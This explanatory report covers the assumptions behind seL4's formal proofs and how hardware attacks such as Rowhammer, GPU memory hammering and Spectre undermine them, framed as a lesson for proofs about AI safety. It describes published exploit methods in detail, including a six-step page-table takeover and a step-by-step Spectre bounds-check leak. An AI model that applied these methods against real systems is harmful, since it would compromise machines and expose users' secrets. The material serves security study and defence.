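# Hardware attacks on formally verified software, and what they predict for proofs that model the physical world

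## What does a proof about software assume about the hardware?

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program, as modelled, has a stated property. A proof covers every case the model allows, not just the cases a tester thinks to try, so it can rule out whole classes of error. Nobody can prove a theorem about a physical chip, so a proof about software relies on a hardware model, which is a mathematical description of the processor and memory. The theorem applies to the real machine only to the extent that the machine behaves as the model describes.

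Security researchers have found many ways to exploit differences between hardware and the model of it that a proof assumes. Some attacks make the hardware behave in ways the model rules out, for example by corrupting memory. Others recover secrets from effects the model leaves out, such as the time a computation takes. Some researchers now propose using a formal model of the physical world to prove AI systems safe, and that model could also differ from what it describes.

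The best-documented case is seL4, an operating-system kernel that a group in Sydney developed and verified. In July 2009 it became the first kernel with a machine-checked proof that extends down to its source code. Its developers publish a list of the proof's assumptions.

### How the proofs fit together

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, where nothing else can contain its mistakes. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel designed to include only the code that needs that privilege. Heiser (2025), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, puts a well-designed microkernel at around ten thousand lines of source code, compared with some 20 million for Linux. seL4 isolates programs from one another and lets them communicate only through channels that the system's designer set up. To use any resource, a program must present a capability, a token that grants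 specific rights to one object, such as a page of memory.

The chain of proofs begins with the abstract specification, a description in formal logic of what the kernel does in response to each system call, interrupt and fault. It covers the effects and leaves out how the kernel achieves them. Below it comes an executable specification, which contains the data structures and algorithms of the real design, and below that the C code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, linked these layers by proofs of refinement. A lower layer refines a higher one if everything the lower layer can do is something the higher layer allows. Take A as the abstract specification, C as the C code, s as a starting state and e as a sequence of events such as system calls and interrupts. With execution(X, s, e) as the set of observable states that X can reach, the definition is:

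C refines A ⇔ for all s and e: execution(C, s, e) ⊆ execution(A, s, e)

Verifiers call the result functional correctness. It rules out crashes, buffer overflows and null-pointer errors in the C code, because the specification allows none of them. It also lets people reason about the kernel from the specification alone.

A compiler turns the C code into the binary instructions that the processor runs, and compilers have bugs. On some platforms the seL4 team therefore checks the compiler's output. Automatic tools interpret the binary using a formal model of the instruction set architecture (ISA), the documented behaviour of a processor's instructions that programmers and compilers rely on. The tools then translate the binary and the C code into a common form and use automatic solvers to try to show that matching pieces behave identically. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) point out in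 *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that this last step depends on outside solvers, so the whole chain is not strictly one theorem in one prover. The check does remove the need to trust the compiler and linker.

The chain of refinement proofs stops at the ISA, and none connects the formal ISA to the chip. The ISA does not describe the microarchitecture beneath it, the internal parts of a processor such as caches and branch predictors. The Arm and RISC-V specifications both now have formal versions, but Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that nothing guarantees that a manufacturer's processor implements them correctly.

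The team wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that helps people construct proofs in formal logic). A small core of Isabelle checks every step, and a separate program can check the finished proof again. The proof still depends on the logic being consistent and the checker being correct, but the developers consider these assumptions much safer than the ones they make about the machine.

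Experience so far supports that view. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. This is the project's account of its own kernel, but outside tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a functional correctness proof, agree with it. Researchers used the tool Csmith to look for errors in CompCert and other C compilers. After about six processor-years of testing, CompCert was the only compiler in which they found no wrongly generated code.

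### Integrity, confidentiality and noninterference

A correct implementation of a bad specification would still be insecure, so the seL4 team also proved security properties of the specification. By the integrity theorem, a running program can change the system's state only in ways its capabilities authorise. The team also proved that no program's authority grows in a suitably configured system. For example, if program B has only read access to program A's memory, B cannot alter A, even through system calls. Another property, availability, prevents one program from blocking another's authorised use of resources.

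Confidentiality is harder to state. A program can learn a secret without ever reading it, if the secret influences something that the program can read. The formal version of confidentiality is noninterference: changing a secret changes nothing that an unauthorised observer can see. To express this, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, divide the system into partitions, each containing some programs with their memory and kernel objects. They then compare two runs of the whole system. In simplified notation:

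s ≈ t on the scheduler and on sources(n, s, p) ⇒ s′ ≈ t′ on p

Here s and t are any two reachable states of the system, and s′ and t′ are any states that follow from them after n steps. ≈ means that two states agree on the parts named. The set sources(n, s, p) contains p and the other partitions that the security policy permits to send information to p during those steps. Everything outside that set, apart from the scheduler, is secret from p. So s and t can differ in any of these secrets, and p still ends up with the same contents. This version of noninterference lets a partition learn that others have run, because every partition may know the fixed schedule, but hides what they did.

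An implementation can refine a specification that satisfies noninterference and still leak secrets. Suppose the specification lets the kernel return either of two values. An implementation that used a secret to choose between them would obey the specification and leak the secret. Murray and colleagues had to remove every such choice that a user's program could observe, which took about 23 of the 51 person-months they spent on the proof. They could not remove the same problem from the ISA, which leaves open how long an instruction takes. A processor whose timing depends on a secret still conforms to the ISA.

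The theorem also needs an observation model, the list of things a proof assumes an attacker can see. In the seL4 proof an attacker sees the machine's registers and the memory pages it has permission to read. Time appears only as a count of ticks from the kernel's timer. Within those limits, Murray and colleagues assume that all software outside the kernel is malicious and cooperating, and that the attacker knows the code and configuration of the entire system and can run any sequence of instructions.

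### Which proofs hold on which processors

The theorems proved about seL4 differ from one processor to another, although people often describe it simply as "verified". The table below combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements. A dash means the project has not announced the proof for that configuration.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Binary correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
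|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | – | – | – |
| 32-bit Arm, real-time (MCS) version | In progress | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time (MCS) version | Yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | – | – | – |

Several entries are recent. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced that the company Proofcraft had finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, and the team presented the extended proofs at the seL4 Summit (2026) in September. The functional correctness proof for the real-time version on RISC-V, which supports systems where critical and less critical tasks share a processor, also dates from 2026. The binary proof for RISC-V was already complete by 2021, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality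 established for RISC-V* (2021).

On 64-bit Arm, seL4 has no binary proof, so users must still trust the compiler. On x86, the processor family used in most desktop computers and servers, not even integrity has been proved. All the verified configurations use a single processor core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules verification of a multicore version to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

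### The published assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions. Functional correctness depends on six of them. Integrity and confidentiality depend on the same six, because those theorems apply to the C code only through functional correctness. Only confidentiality depends on the seventh, which is about side channels.

The proofs assume that two pieces of code they don't cover are correct. The first is the kernel's hand-written assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, which is mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware. The second is the boot code, roughly 1,200 lines that load the kernel and bring it into the consistent starting state from which every theorem begins.

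The general hardware assumption is that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and its owner runs it within its intended operating conditions. The Foundation notes that if a cosmic ray changes a value in memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply. Heiser writes that the proof also guarantees nothing under deliberate interference, including irradiation, overclocking and Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts memory by accessing it intensively.

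A separate assumption covers hardware management. Processors keep copies of recently used data in caches and recent address translations in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). Software has to maintain both, for instance by clearing out-of-date entries. The model does not include caches or the TLB, so the proofs assume that the assembly code manages them correctly and that managing them has no effect on the kernel's behaviour.

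A verified kernel can crash if its proof relies on a false assumption about the hardware. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a defect that let a program crash the whole system by asking a 32-bit Arm kernel to perform cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer mapped. Every earlier version had the defect, and so did verified configurations. Triggering it required particular authority over memory, which systems built with the project's two main static frameworks do not grant to their components. The kernel's proof against crashing contained no error, but the verifiers had assumed that the cache operation was harmless.

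The same release fixed a fault in Arm hypervisor configurations, including verified ones. The kernel did not properly save and restore a processor register when it switched between threads, so one thread could overwrite another's value. Murray and colleagues had described a similar fault as a hypothetical, in which someone moves the kernel to a processor with extra registers and the kernel fails to clear them when it switches partitions. In that case the proof still succeeds although information leaks. Version 17.0.0 followed later in 2026, after an audit of the code that the proofs do not cover. A number of the reports came from the AI company Anthropic.

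Virtual memory, which gives each program its own set of addresses, is a less clear-cut case. The processor's memory management unit (MMU) translates these addresses into physical locations. The kernel uses this translation to keep programs apart, and the team has fully verified that use. But translation also affects the kernel's own reads and writes. The execution model assumes that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs, and the team justifies this by proving a set of conditions on the kernel's behaviour. The proof checker cannot verify that the set is complete. The Foundation says that readers have to trust the team on this, and that human error is possible.

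Direct memory access (DMA) lets devices such as network cards read and write memory without going through the processor. The model contains only the processor and its MMU. A faulty or hostile device could overwrite the kernel, so the proofs assume that DMA devices are absent or well behaved. In practice, the drivers for DMA devices need to be verified separately. Some machines have hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, but none of the verified configurations takes it into account.

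The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model captures every relevant information side channel. A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals information the program never outputs. This assumption differs from the rest because the Foundation states that it is false. The theorem is still valid, but it applies only to channels in the model. These include storage channels within the kernel, where information passes through registers or memory contents, but not timing channels.

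Murray and colleagues identified timing channels that certainly existed in the kernel they verified. A partition could delay the next partition's start by making a system call just before its own time ran out, and partitions sharing a cache could affect the speed of each other's memory accesses. The team knew of countermeasures, such as clearing the caches at every switch, but these reduced performance, and they argued that nobody could eliminate such channels completely on modern commodity hardware. In June, Sison (2026) reported in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* that work was still under way to verify time protection, the isolation that would stop one program from affecting the timing another can observe.

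The confidentiality proof also depends on how the system is set up. In the 2013 version, the designer had to disable every interrupt except the timer's, so device drivers had to check their devices repeatedly instead of waiting for a signal. Communication channels between partitions also had to be permanent, because destroying one notifies the parties at both ends. A designer can check both conditions before the system goes into use, and neither concerns faulty hardware.

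### Three ways to defeat a valid proof

Murray and colleagues observe that novel attacks have broken many published security proofs, and they give three reasons. The proof may be logically invalid, its assumptions may be unrealistic, or the property may be weaker than people took it to be. Machine checking has made invalid proofs very unlikely. Hardware attacks work through the assumptions and the property, and they can defeat a proof in which every step is right. They do so in three ways:

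1. An attacker makes a stated assumption false. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so intensively that bits change in neighbouring rows, which it has no permission to write.
2. An attacker sees something outside the observation model. In a Spectre attack, a program measures how quickly it can read certain addresses and infers secret data from traces that another computation left in the cache.
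3. The model is wrong about ordinary reads and writes. A kernel might store a new value in main memory while an old copy remains in the cache, so that its next read returns the old copy where the model returns the new value.

When an attacker falsifies a proof's assumption about memory, the guarantees of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality no longer apply to the machine. An attacker who only observes the machine leaves functional correctness and integrity intact. The kernel still does exactly what its specification allows, and the noninterference theorem still holds for registers and memory contents. But the attacker learns a secret through a channel the theorem doesn't cover, and if that secret is a password or key, may then use it to change data while appearing legitimate.

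An error in the model of reads and writes can be as damaging as corrupted memory, but it needs no abuse of the hardware. The processor may be working as its makers intended, within its operating conditions, while the verifiers have described it wrongly. The seL4 hardware assumption covers both problems, since it requires an untampered machine and an accurate model, but they need different repairs. If the model is wrong, verifiers can correct it and prove the theorem again. If an attacker can push the machine out of the state that the model describes, a more careful description of normal operation will not help, and someone has to change the hardware or the way the software uses it.

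## How can a program change memory it never writes to?

A program can change memory it never writes to by reading its own memory fast enough. Nearly every computer's main memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as electric charge. Reads that switch one row of a chip on and off hundreds of thousands of times in a few hundredths of a second can drain charge from the rows beside it and change the bits stored there. Rowhammer attacks exploit this effect. The program has permission for every read it makes, so no check in the processor or the kernel stops it.

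### Charge, rows and refresh

A DRAM cell consists of a capacitor, which holds a charge, and a transistor, which connects the capacitor to the rest of the chip. The cells form a grid, with a wire called a wordline running along each row. Raising the wordline's voltage, which is called activating the row, connects the row's cells to a row buffer that reads them. Reading drains the cells, so the row buffer immediately writes the charge back. Rows that share a row buffer form a bank, and the chip must close the active row in a bank before it can activate another.

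Capacitors also leak charge when nothing is reading them. The memory controller, which sends the processor's requests to the memory, therefore has every row refreshed (read and written back) at regular intervals. For DDR3, the generation of memory common in the early 2010s, the standard interval is 64 milliseconds. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips.

*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that repeatedly activating one row makes some cells in neighbouring rows leak charge much faster. The researchers could not confirm the cause without device-level analysis, but they proposed three mechanisms that at least one major manufacturer agreed were possible. The changing voltage on a wordline could partly switch on the transistors in the next row, charge could flow through unintended conductive bridges between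 cells, or energetic charge carriers from the activated row could end up in its neighbours. Manufacturers fit more memory on a chip by making cells smaller and packing them closer together, which leaves each cell with less charge to lose and less insulation from the next.

The test program was a short loop that needed no special privileges. It read two addresses in different rows of the same bank, flushed both from the processor's cache so that the next reads had to go to DRAM, and repeated. Alternating between the rows forced the chip to close and reopen them each time. On one computer with an Intel Haswell processor, the loop changed 11,404 bits of a 2 GB module from 0 to 1 when the module held all zeros, and 11,467 bits from 1 to 0 when it held all ones. When the program read only one address, the row stayed open and no bits changed, which shows that the errors come from repeatedly opening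 and closing rows rather than from the reads themselves.

To flip a bit, an attacker has to disturb its row enough before the next refresh. Kim and colleagues activated a row every 55 nanoseconds, close to the fastest rate that the memory standard allows. The number of activations that fit between two refreshes is:

64 ms ÷ 55 ns ≈ 1.16 million

Refreshing takes up a little of that time, so the researchers put the maximum at 1.14 million activations. In the three modules they examined most closely, errors began at 139,000, 155,000 and 284,000 activations. An attacker can therefore activate a row about eight times as often as it takes to cause errors in the weakest of these modules.

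The same figures show how often the memory would need refreshing to prevent errors. At 55 nanoseconds each, 139,000 activations take about 7.6 milliseconds, and the researchers found that errors disappeared once they refreshed the memory at least every 8 milliseconds. Refreshing at about that rate would take up 11 to 35 per cent of the memory's time, compared with 1.4 to 4.5 per cent at the standard rate.

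Kim and colleagues tested 129 modules from three major manufacturers and found errors in 110, including every one made in 2012 or 2013. *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016), a later summary of the work, dates the earliest vulnerable module to 2010. Only two of the tested modules were made before that year, and neither had errors. The seL4 team completed its proof in July 2009, so the assumption that memory keeps its contents may well have been true of the memory then on sale. It became false for later hardware without any change to the proof.

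Ordinary factory testing could easily miss the problem. The cells that flip under hammering are mostly different from the cells that leak fastest on their own, and finding every cell that hammering can flip in a module could take days. The industry knew about the effect by 2012, when Intel filed patent applications on "row hammer", but vendors may have seen it only as a reliability problem.

### From one flipped bit to the whole machine

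Most random changes to memory would crash a program or do nothing. Rowhammer is more useful to an attacker because it is repeatable. In Kim and colleagues' tests, more than 70 per cent of the affected cells flipped in all ten rounds. Nearly every affected cell also flips in only one direction, because hammering only removes charge. An attacker can find a weak cell in memory they control, then get the kernel to store something valuable there.

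In 2015, Seaborn and Dullien did this to a page table for Project Zero, Google's security research team. A page table is the structure in which a kernel records the physical location of each page of a program's memory, and it sits in DRAM like other data. On 64-bit x86 processors, each entry is a 64-bit number. Bits 12 to 51 give the physical page, and most of the other bits are flags, such as the one that controls whether the program may write to the page.

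Pages are 4 KiB, or 2¹² bytes, so bit 20 of an entry is also bit 20 of the physical address. Suppose an entry has the hexadecimal value 1A2C5067. The last three digits are flags, and the page starts at address 1A2C5000. If bit 20 flips from 0 to 1, the entry becomes 1A3C5067:

1A3C5000 − 1A2C5000 = 100000 (hexadecimal) = 2²⁰ bytes = 1 MiB

The program's virtual address now refers to a page 1 MiB further on, with the same permissions as before. Flipping bit 12 would move the mapping to an adjacent page, and flipping bit 51 would point it far beyond the memory of any ordinary computer.

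The attacker wants the altered entry to point to another of the attacker's own page tables. Seaborn and Dullien's program did this in six steps:

1. It allocated a large block of memory and hammered pairs of addresses in it until it found a bit that flipped at a useful position in a 64-bit word.
2. It filled most of the computer's memory with page tables. To do this it mapped one file at thousands of different virtual addresses, which forced the kernel to create a new page table for each mapping. Filling 3 GB took about three seconds.
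3. Partway through, it gave the page containing the weak cell back to the kernel, which was then likely to reuse it for a page table.
4. It hammered the same rows as before. If the bit flipped, one entry now pointed to a different physical page. Page tables filled most of memory, so this page was probably one of them.
5. It checked all its mappings. Every page of the file started with a marker value, so a mapping without the marker revealed the altered entry.
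6. It used that mapping to write entries of its own into the page table, and so gained read and write access to all of physical memory.

The program then overwrote the start of a utility that Linux runs with administrator ("root") privileges, and launched the utility. The attack did not exploit a kernel bug, and the MMU correctly followed the page tables in memory throughout.

Their second exploit attacked something closer to a verified program. Native Client, a Google sandbox, checked machine code before running it and rejected unsafe instructions. The exploit filled memory with approved code and hammered it until a bit changed in one of the instructions that kept jumps inside the sandbox. About 13 per cent of the possible flips in that instruction sequence would let the exploit escape. The check was sound, but the processor then ran code that Native Client had not checked. seL4's binary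 proofs are exposed in the same way, since they apply to a particular sequence of instructions that the processor reads from memory.

Seaborn and Dullien saw flips in 15 of the 29 laptops they tested, though they warned that the sample was not representative. They saw none in a group of desktop computers, possibly because those machines had error-correcting memory.

### The contest inside the memory chip

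After a firmware update, one of the laptops took almost 40 minutes to produce a bit flip, up from under five. Seaborn and Dullien guessed that the update had raised the memory's refresh rate, which would make flips rarer but not impossible.

From DDR4 onwards, manufacturers built a more selective defence, target row refresh (TRR), into the chips. The chip watches for rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Counting activations for every row was impractical, so the chip tracks only a few rows at a time. Attackers responded by hammering many rows at once. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the TRRespass attack overwhelmed the tracker with decoy rows. The later Blacksmith attack also activated the real targets more often than the decoys, and flipped up to 550,000 bits per gigabyte of DDR4.

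Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits with the data, usually enough to correct one wrong bit in a 64-bit word and detect two. In one of the worst modules Kim and colleagues tested, hammering left 181,856 words with two wrong bits, 2,248 with three and 18 with four. When a word has three or more wrong bits, this kind of ECC can pass on corrupted data without warning.

DDR5 memory has a more advanced version of TRR and error correction inside the chips. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, reverse-engineered the new TRR and found that it had fewer gaps, spread over many refresh intervals. To exploit them, an attack has to stay in sync with thousands of refresh operations, and earlier techniques fell out of sync. Phoenix detects missed refreshes and corrects its timing. It flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 devices tested, and the researchers used it to gain root access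 to a computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds.

That time is the fastest case, and the test covered a narrow range of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*, SK Hynix made all 15 modules between 2021 and 2024, and the researchers tried only AMD's Zen 4 processors. The result therefore doesn't show how other manufacturers' DDR5 would perform. Still, it shows that error correction inside the chip is not enough on its own, as the ETH Zurich researchers also said in a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025).

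Google worked with ETH Zurich on Phoenix. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* argues that TRR and ECC both rely on chance, with too little randomness to stop an attacker who understands how they work. Google favours per-row activation counting (PRAC), in which the memory counts each row's activations and alerts the system when a count gets too high. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, has approved PRAC for future versions of DDR5 and for LPDDR6, but current DDR5 systems don't support it. Some other proposed defences have their own security proofs, which a later section examines.

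### Graphics memory

Graphics processors (GPUs) have their own memory, often a type called GDDR6, which is harder to hammer than ordinary DRAM because it refreshes faster and takes longer to access. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, reported the first successful attack on this memory, in an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation GPU. They produced only eight bit flips across four memory banks, but by changing the stored parameters of machine-learning models they reduced the models' accuracy by up to 80 per cent.

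Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, then attacked the GPU's page tables. The driver (the software that manages the GPU) normally keeps these tables away from users' data, but when the space reserved for them runs out, it creates a new table region among ordinary pages. The researchers found an efficient way to fill the reserved space and a timing side channel that showed when the driver had created a new region. When the GPU's memory was almost full, the new region pushed some data out to the computer's main memory, which took a measurable amount of time. They could then steer a page table onto a weak cell and gain access to all of the GPU's memory.

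From there, the attackers stole secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and took over the rest of the computer, even with its input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) switched on. An IOMMU restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. The GPU needs access to some of the driver's data to work, and the driver trusted that data, so the attackers corrupted it and obtained a root shell. This bears on seL4's assumption that devices with direct memory access are absent or well behaved. An IOMMU can limit where a compromised device writes, but a driver that trusts what the device writes is still vulnerable.

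GPUBreach works only with ECC off. Two cloud providers that the team checked rented out such GPUs with ECC off by default, probably because ECC can slow the GPU by up to 10 per cent and uses about 6 per cent of its memory. NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on as the main defence, but GPUThor, an attack that Lin and colleagues disclosed to NVIDIA in April 2026, works even with ECC on. Its designers found that GPUs merge repeated requests for the same row, which had weakened earlier attacks, so they spread the requests across separate groups of threads and separate parts of the row. They also found that the memory's TRR acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, so they could hammer heavily between those actions.

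On four GPU models with ECC off, GPUThor flipped between about 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With ECC on, the team tested only the A6000, where the attack caused about one uncorrectable double-bit error per hour. Such an error normally shuts the GPU down until someone resets it, which is enough to deny service to other users. But the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop, and the attacker's program can keep using the corrupted data until then. The researchers used this delay, along with rarer triple-bit errors that ECC "corrects" to the wrong value, to escalate their privileges with ECC on.

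These results apply to workstation GPUs. Many server GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead, and when GPUBreach appeared in 2026, nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on the HBM2 and HBM3 in those GPUs.

### Software defences and their assumptions

Memory in computers already in use is hard to replace, so researchers have also proposed software defences. Each depends on an assumption about what an attacker has to do. Gruss, Lipp and colleagues (2017) sorted the existing defences by their assumptions in *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses* and built an attack that got past all of them. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues later got past several newer defences in *PThammer*. The table lists some of the assumptions and the techniques that falsified them.

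| Defence | Assumption | Technique that falsified it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid the instruction that flushes the cache | Hammering needs that instruction | Ordinary reads chosen to push data out of the cache |
| Look for rapid switching between rows in one bank | Hammering needs at least two addresses | Hammering a single address |
| Monitor the processor's performance counters | The counters register the attack | Hammering from inside an SGX enclave, a protected area that the counters exclude |
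| Stop programs from using up all the memory | An attacker has to fill memory to control where data goes | Using the operating system's file cache to move the target |
| Keep kernel data physically apart from user data | Only flips in kernel memory give an attacker more privileges | Flipping bits in the instructions of a user program |
| Keep user programs away from rows next to page tables | An attacker can hammer only rows it has permission to read | Making the processor hammer the rows |

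Gruss and colleagues got around the separation of kernel and user data by attacking `sudo`, the program that lets authorised Linux users run commands as root. `sudo` runs outside the kernel, so the defence did not protect it. They flipped bits in its instructions to make it skip the authentication check.

PThammer hammers rows that the attacker has no permission to read. When a program uses a virtual address, the processor looks for a recent translation in the TLB and, if there isn't one, reads the page table. The attacker repeatedly evicts the relevant entries from the TLB and the cache, then accesses an ordinary address of its own. Each access makes the processor fetch the page-table entry from DRAM, which activates the row that holds it. Zhang and colleagues repeated this fast enough to flip bits in neighbouring page tables and gain kernel privileges, even against a defence that put all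 page tables in a separate region of memory.

Cryptographic libraries had made similar assumptions. wolfSSL, for example, added checks to detect tampering with data in one part of memory but trusted variables on the stack, where a program keeps its temporary values. *Mayhem* (Adiletta, Tol and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can flip stack variables and can even change register values. Hammering can't reach the registers themselves, which are inside the processor. But a program may save its registers to the stack when it pauses or calls a function, and if a bit flips there, the processor later loads the wrong value back.

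In most of these cases, the designers of a defence assumed that a behaviour common to all known attacks was necessary for any attack.

### What this means for seL4

Nobody appears to have published a Rowhammer attack on seL4, so what follows is an inference from how Rowhammer works. Researchers have injected random bit flips into seL4, as a later section describes, but that is different from an attacker hammering chosen rows.

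seL4 keeps its page tables, its capabilities and the saved registers of paused threads in ordinary DRAM. Before it maps a page for a program, it checks that the program holds a suitable capability, and then it writes a page-table entry. After that, the MMU consults only the page tables and the translations it has kept from them. If hammering changes an entry, the program gains access that no capability authorised, and the kernel never gets a chance to refuse it.

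The integrity theorem covers 64-bit RISC-V, where bit 2 of a page-table entry controls permission to write. Suppose program B has permission only to read a page belonging to program A. If that bit flips from 0 to 1 in B's entry for the page, B can write to it, which the integrity theorem rules out. A flip in the address part of the entry could give B access to another program's page. A flip in a stored capability might change its rights or the object it refers to, and the kernel would then act on the altered capability because its code is working correctly.

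Functional correctness fails as well. The proof relies on the kernel's data being consistent whenever the kernel starts to handle a system call. The verifiers proved that every kernel operation preserves this consistency, but a bit flip can break it without any kernel operation. The next system call can then start from a state that the proof doesn't cover, with no guarantee of what the kernel will do.

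An attacker could also learn secrets without changing any of the kernel's data. Kim and colleagues found that whether a cell flips depends partly on the data stored in nearby cells. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack called RAMBleed, which hammers rows that hold the secret and infers it from which bits flip in the attacker's own memory. Changing the secret therefore changes what the attacker can read in its own pages, and noninterference is the claim that this can't happen.

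On vulnerable memory, two assumptions of the seL4 security proofs contradict each other. Murray and colleagues allow the attacker to run any sequence of instructions, while the hardware assumption requires memory to keep its contents whatever instructions run. A hammering program uses only reads it has permission to make, on a machine running at its normal speed and voltage. The machine's owner can't easily check whether the assumption holds because, as Seaborn and Dullien point out, testing can show that a machine is vulnerable but not that it is safe.

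A real attack on seL4 could still be harder than the one on Linux. The Linux exploit filled memory with page tables because any program can cause Linux to create more of them. In seL4, a program can create page tables only if it holds a capability to unused memory, and many systems with a fixed design don't give their components any. The attacker would need a weak cell that is already in a useful place and within reach of rows it could hammer. Such a system may be safer in practice, but the integrity theorem does not cover this protection.

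seL4 also lets the system's designer choose which physical memory each program gets. A designer could leave unused rows between programs, so that hammering by one program would disturb only empty memory. For this to work, the designer has to know which rows are really next to each other. Manufacturers decide how row addresses correspond to physical positions, and they redirect faulty rows to spare ones elsewhere on the chip. The empty gap also has to be wide enough, and the Half-Double attack has flipped bits in rows beyond the immediate neighbours of the ones it hammered.

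## How can a processor leak data that the program was forbidden to read?

Modern processors start work on instructions before they finish checking whether the program should run them. If a check fails, the processor cancels the work and the program never receives the result. But the cancelled instructions may already have loaded data into the cache, and an attacker can find out which data by timing reads. Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, use this to read passwords, keys and other secrets. They change nothing in the victim's memory, and the processor behaves as its documentation describes.

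### Caches, prediction and speculation

A read from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles. A read is much faster if the data is already in a cache, which stores it in blocks called lines, typically 64 bytes long. Programs on the same processor share some caches, so an attacker can use them to monitor a victim program. In Flush+Reload, an attacker removes a line of shared memory from the cache, waits while the victim runs, and then times a read of that line. A fast read means the victim used the line in the meantime.

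Processors also save time by running instructions out of order. They run an instruction as soon as its inputs are ready, even if earlier instructions are still waiting for memory. They then retire the instructions in program order, and the results take effect in the program's registers and memory only at retirement.

An `if` statement compiles to a conditional branch, and the branch's direction may depend on a value that is still being loaded from memory. The processor's branch predictor guesses the direction from what the branch did in the past. The processor saves a checkpoint of its registers and runs the instructions on the predicted path, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor goes back to the checkpoint and takes the other path.

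When a processor undoes mistaken speculative execution, it restores the state that the ISA describes but not the caches. An extra cache line can't make a program compute a wrong answer, so designers had no reason to remove it. According to *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), people had assumed that speculation errors had no security implications. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) explains that a careful attacker can carry information out of speculative execution through the microarchitectural state that remains.

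### Spectre's bounds-check variant

The example that Kocher and colleagues used is two lines of C:

```c
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

Suppose this code belongs to a victim, such as a kernel or a cryptographic library, and the attacker chooses `x`. The first line is a bounds check, which ensures that `x` is a valid position in `array1`. The second line reads the byte at that position, multiplies it by 256, and reads `array2` at the resulting position. The code is correct, and a verifier could prove that it never reads beyond the end of `array1`.

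The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker calls the code several times with valid values of `x`, so that the branch predictor comes to predict that the check will succeed. Researchers call this training the predictor.
2. The attacker removes `array1_size` and `array2` from the cache, either with a flush instruction or by reading enough other data to displace them.
3. The attacker calls the code with `x` equal to the distance from the start of `array1` to a secret byte. If `array1` starts at address 1,000 and the secret is at address 5,000, then `x` is 4,000.
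4. The processor has to fetch `array1_size` from main memory before it can finish the check. Meanwhile it follows the prediction and starts on the second line.
5. It reads `array1[4000]`, which is the secret byte. This read is fast if the victim has used the secret recently, because the secret is then in the cache. Suppose its value is 84, the code for the letter T.
6. It multiplies 84 by 256 to get 21,504 and requests `array2[21504]`, which brings that line into the cache.
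7. `array1_size` arrives and the check fails. The processor restores its registers, and `y` never receives a value. The line containing `array2[21504]` stays in the cache.
8. The attacker times a read of `array2[n * 256]` for every `n` from 0 to 255. Only the read for `n` = 84 is fast, so the secret byte is 84.

Multiplying the byte by 256 puts each of its possible values on its own cache line. Without this, 64 neighbouring values would share a line and the attacker couldn't tell them apart.

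The attacker then repeats the process for the next byte. An attacker without permission to read `array2` can call the code again with a valid `x` and time the call, which tends to be faster when the byte at that position equals the secret. The researchers' unoptimised program read about 10 KB per second on a laptop with an Intel Haswell processor, and it still worked with up to 188 simple instructions between the check and the read.

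They also wrote a version in JavaScript, which web pages run inside a browser. JavaScript has no flush instruction, and Chrome deliberately made its clock imprecise to discourage timing attacks. The researchers instead pushed the data out of the cache with about 2,000 ordinary reads and used a second thread that counted down as a clock. Their script read private memory from the browser process that was running it.

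A programmer can block the attack by inserting an instruction that stops speculation between the check and the read. Compilers could insert one after every branch, but this would slow programs severely. Protecting only the security-critical parts of a program isn't enough, because an attacker can use any suitable code in the same process.

### Indirect branches and Meltdown

An indirect branch jumps to an address that the program looks up while it runs, for example when it calls a function through a pointer. The processor predicts the destination using the branch target buffer (BTB), a table of where recent branches went. On the Intel processors that Kocher and colleagues tested, the predictor used only part of each address and ignored which process had run the branch. An attacker could therefore run branches in their own program that made the processor mispredict a branch in the victim's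 program.

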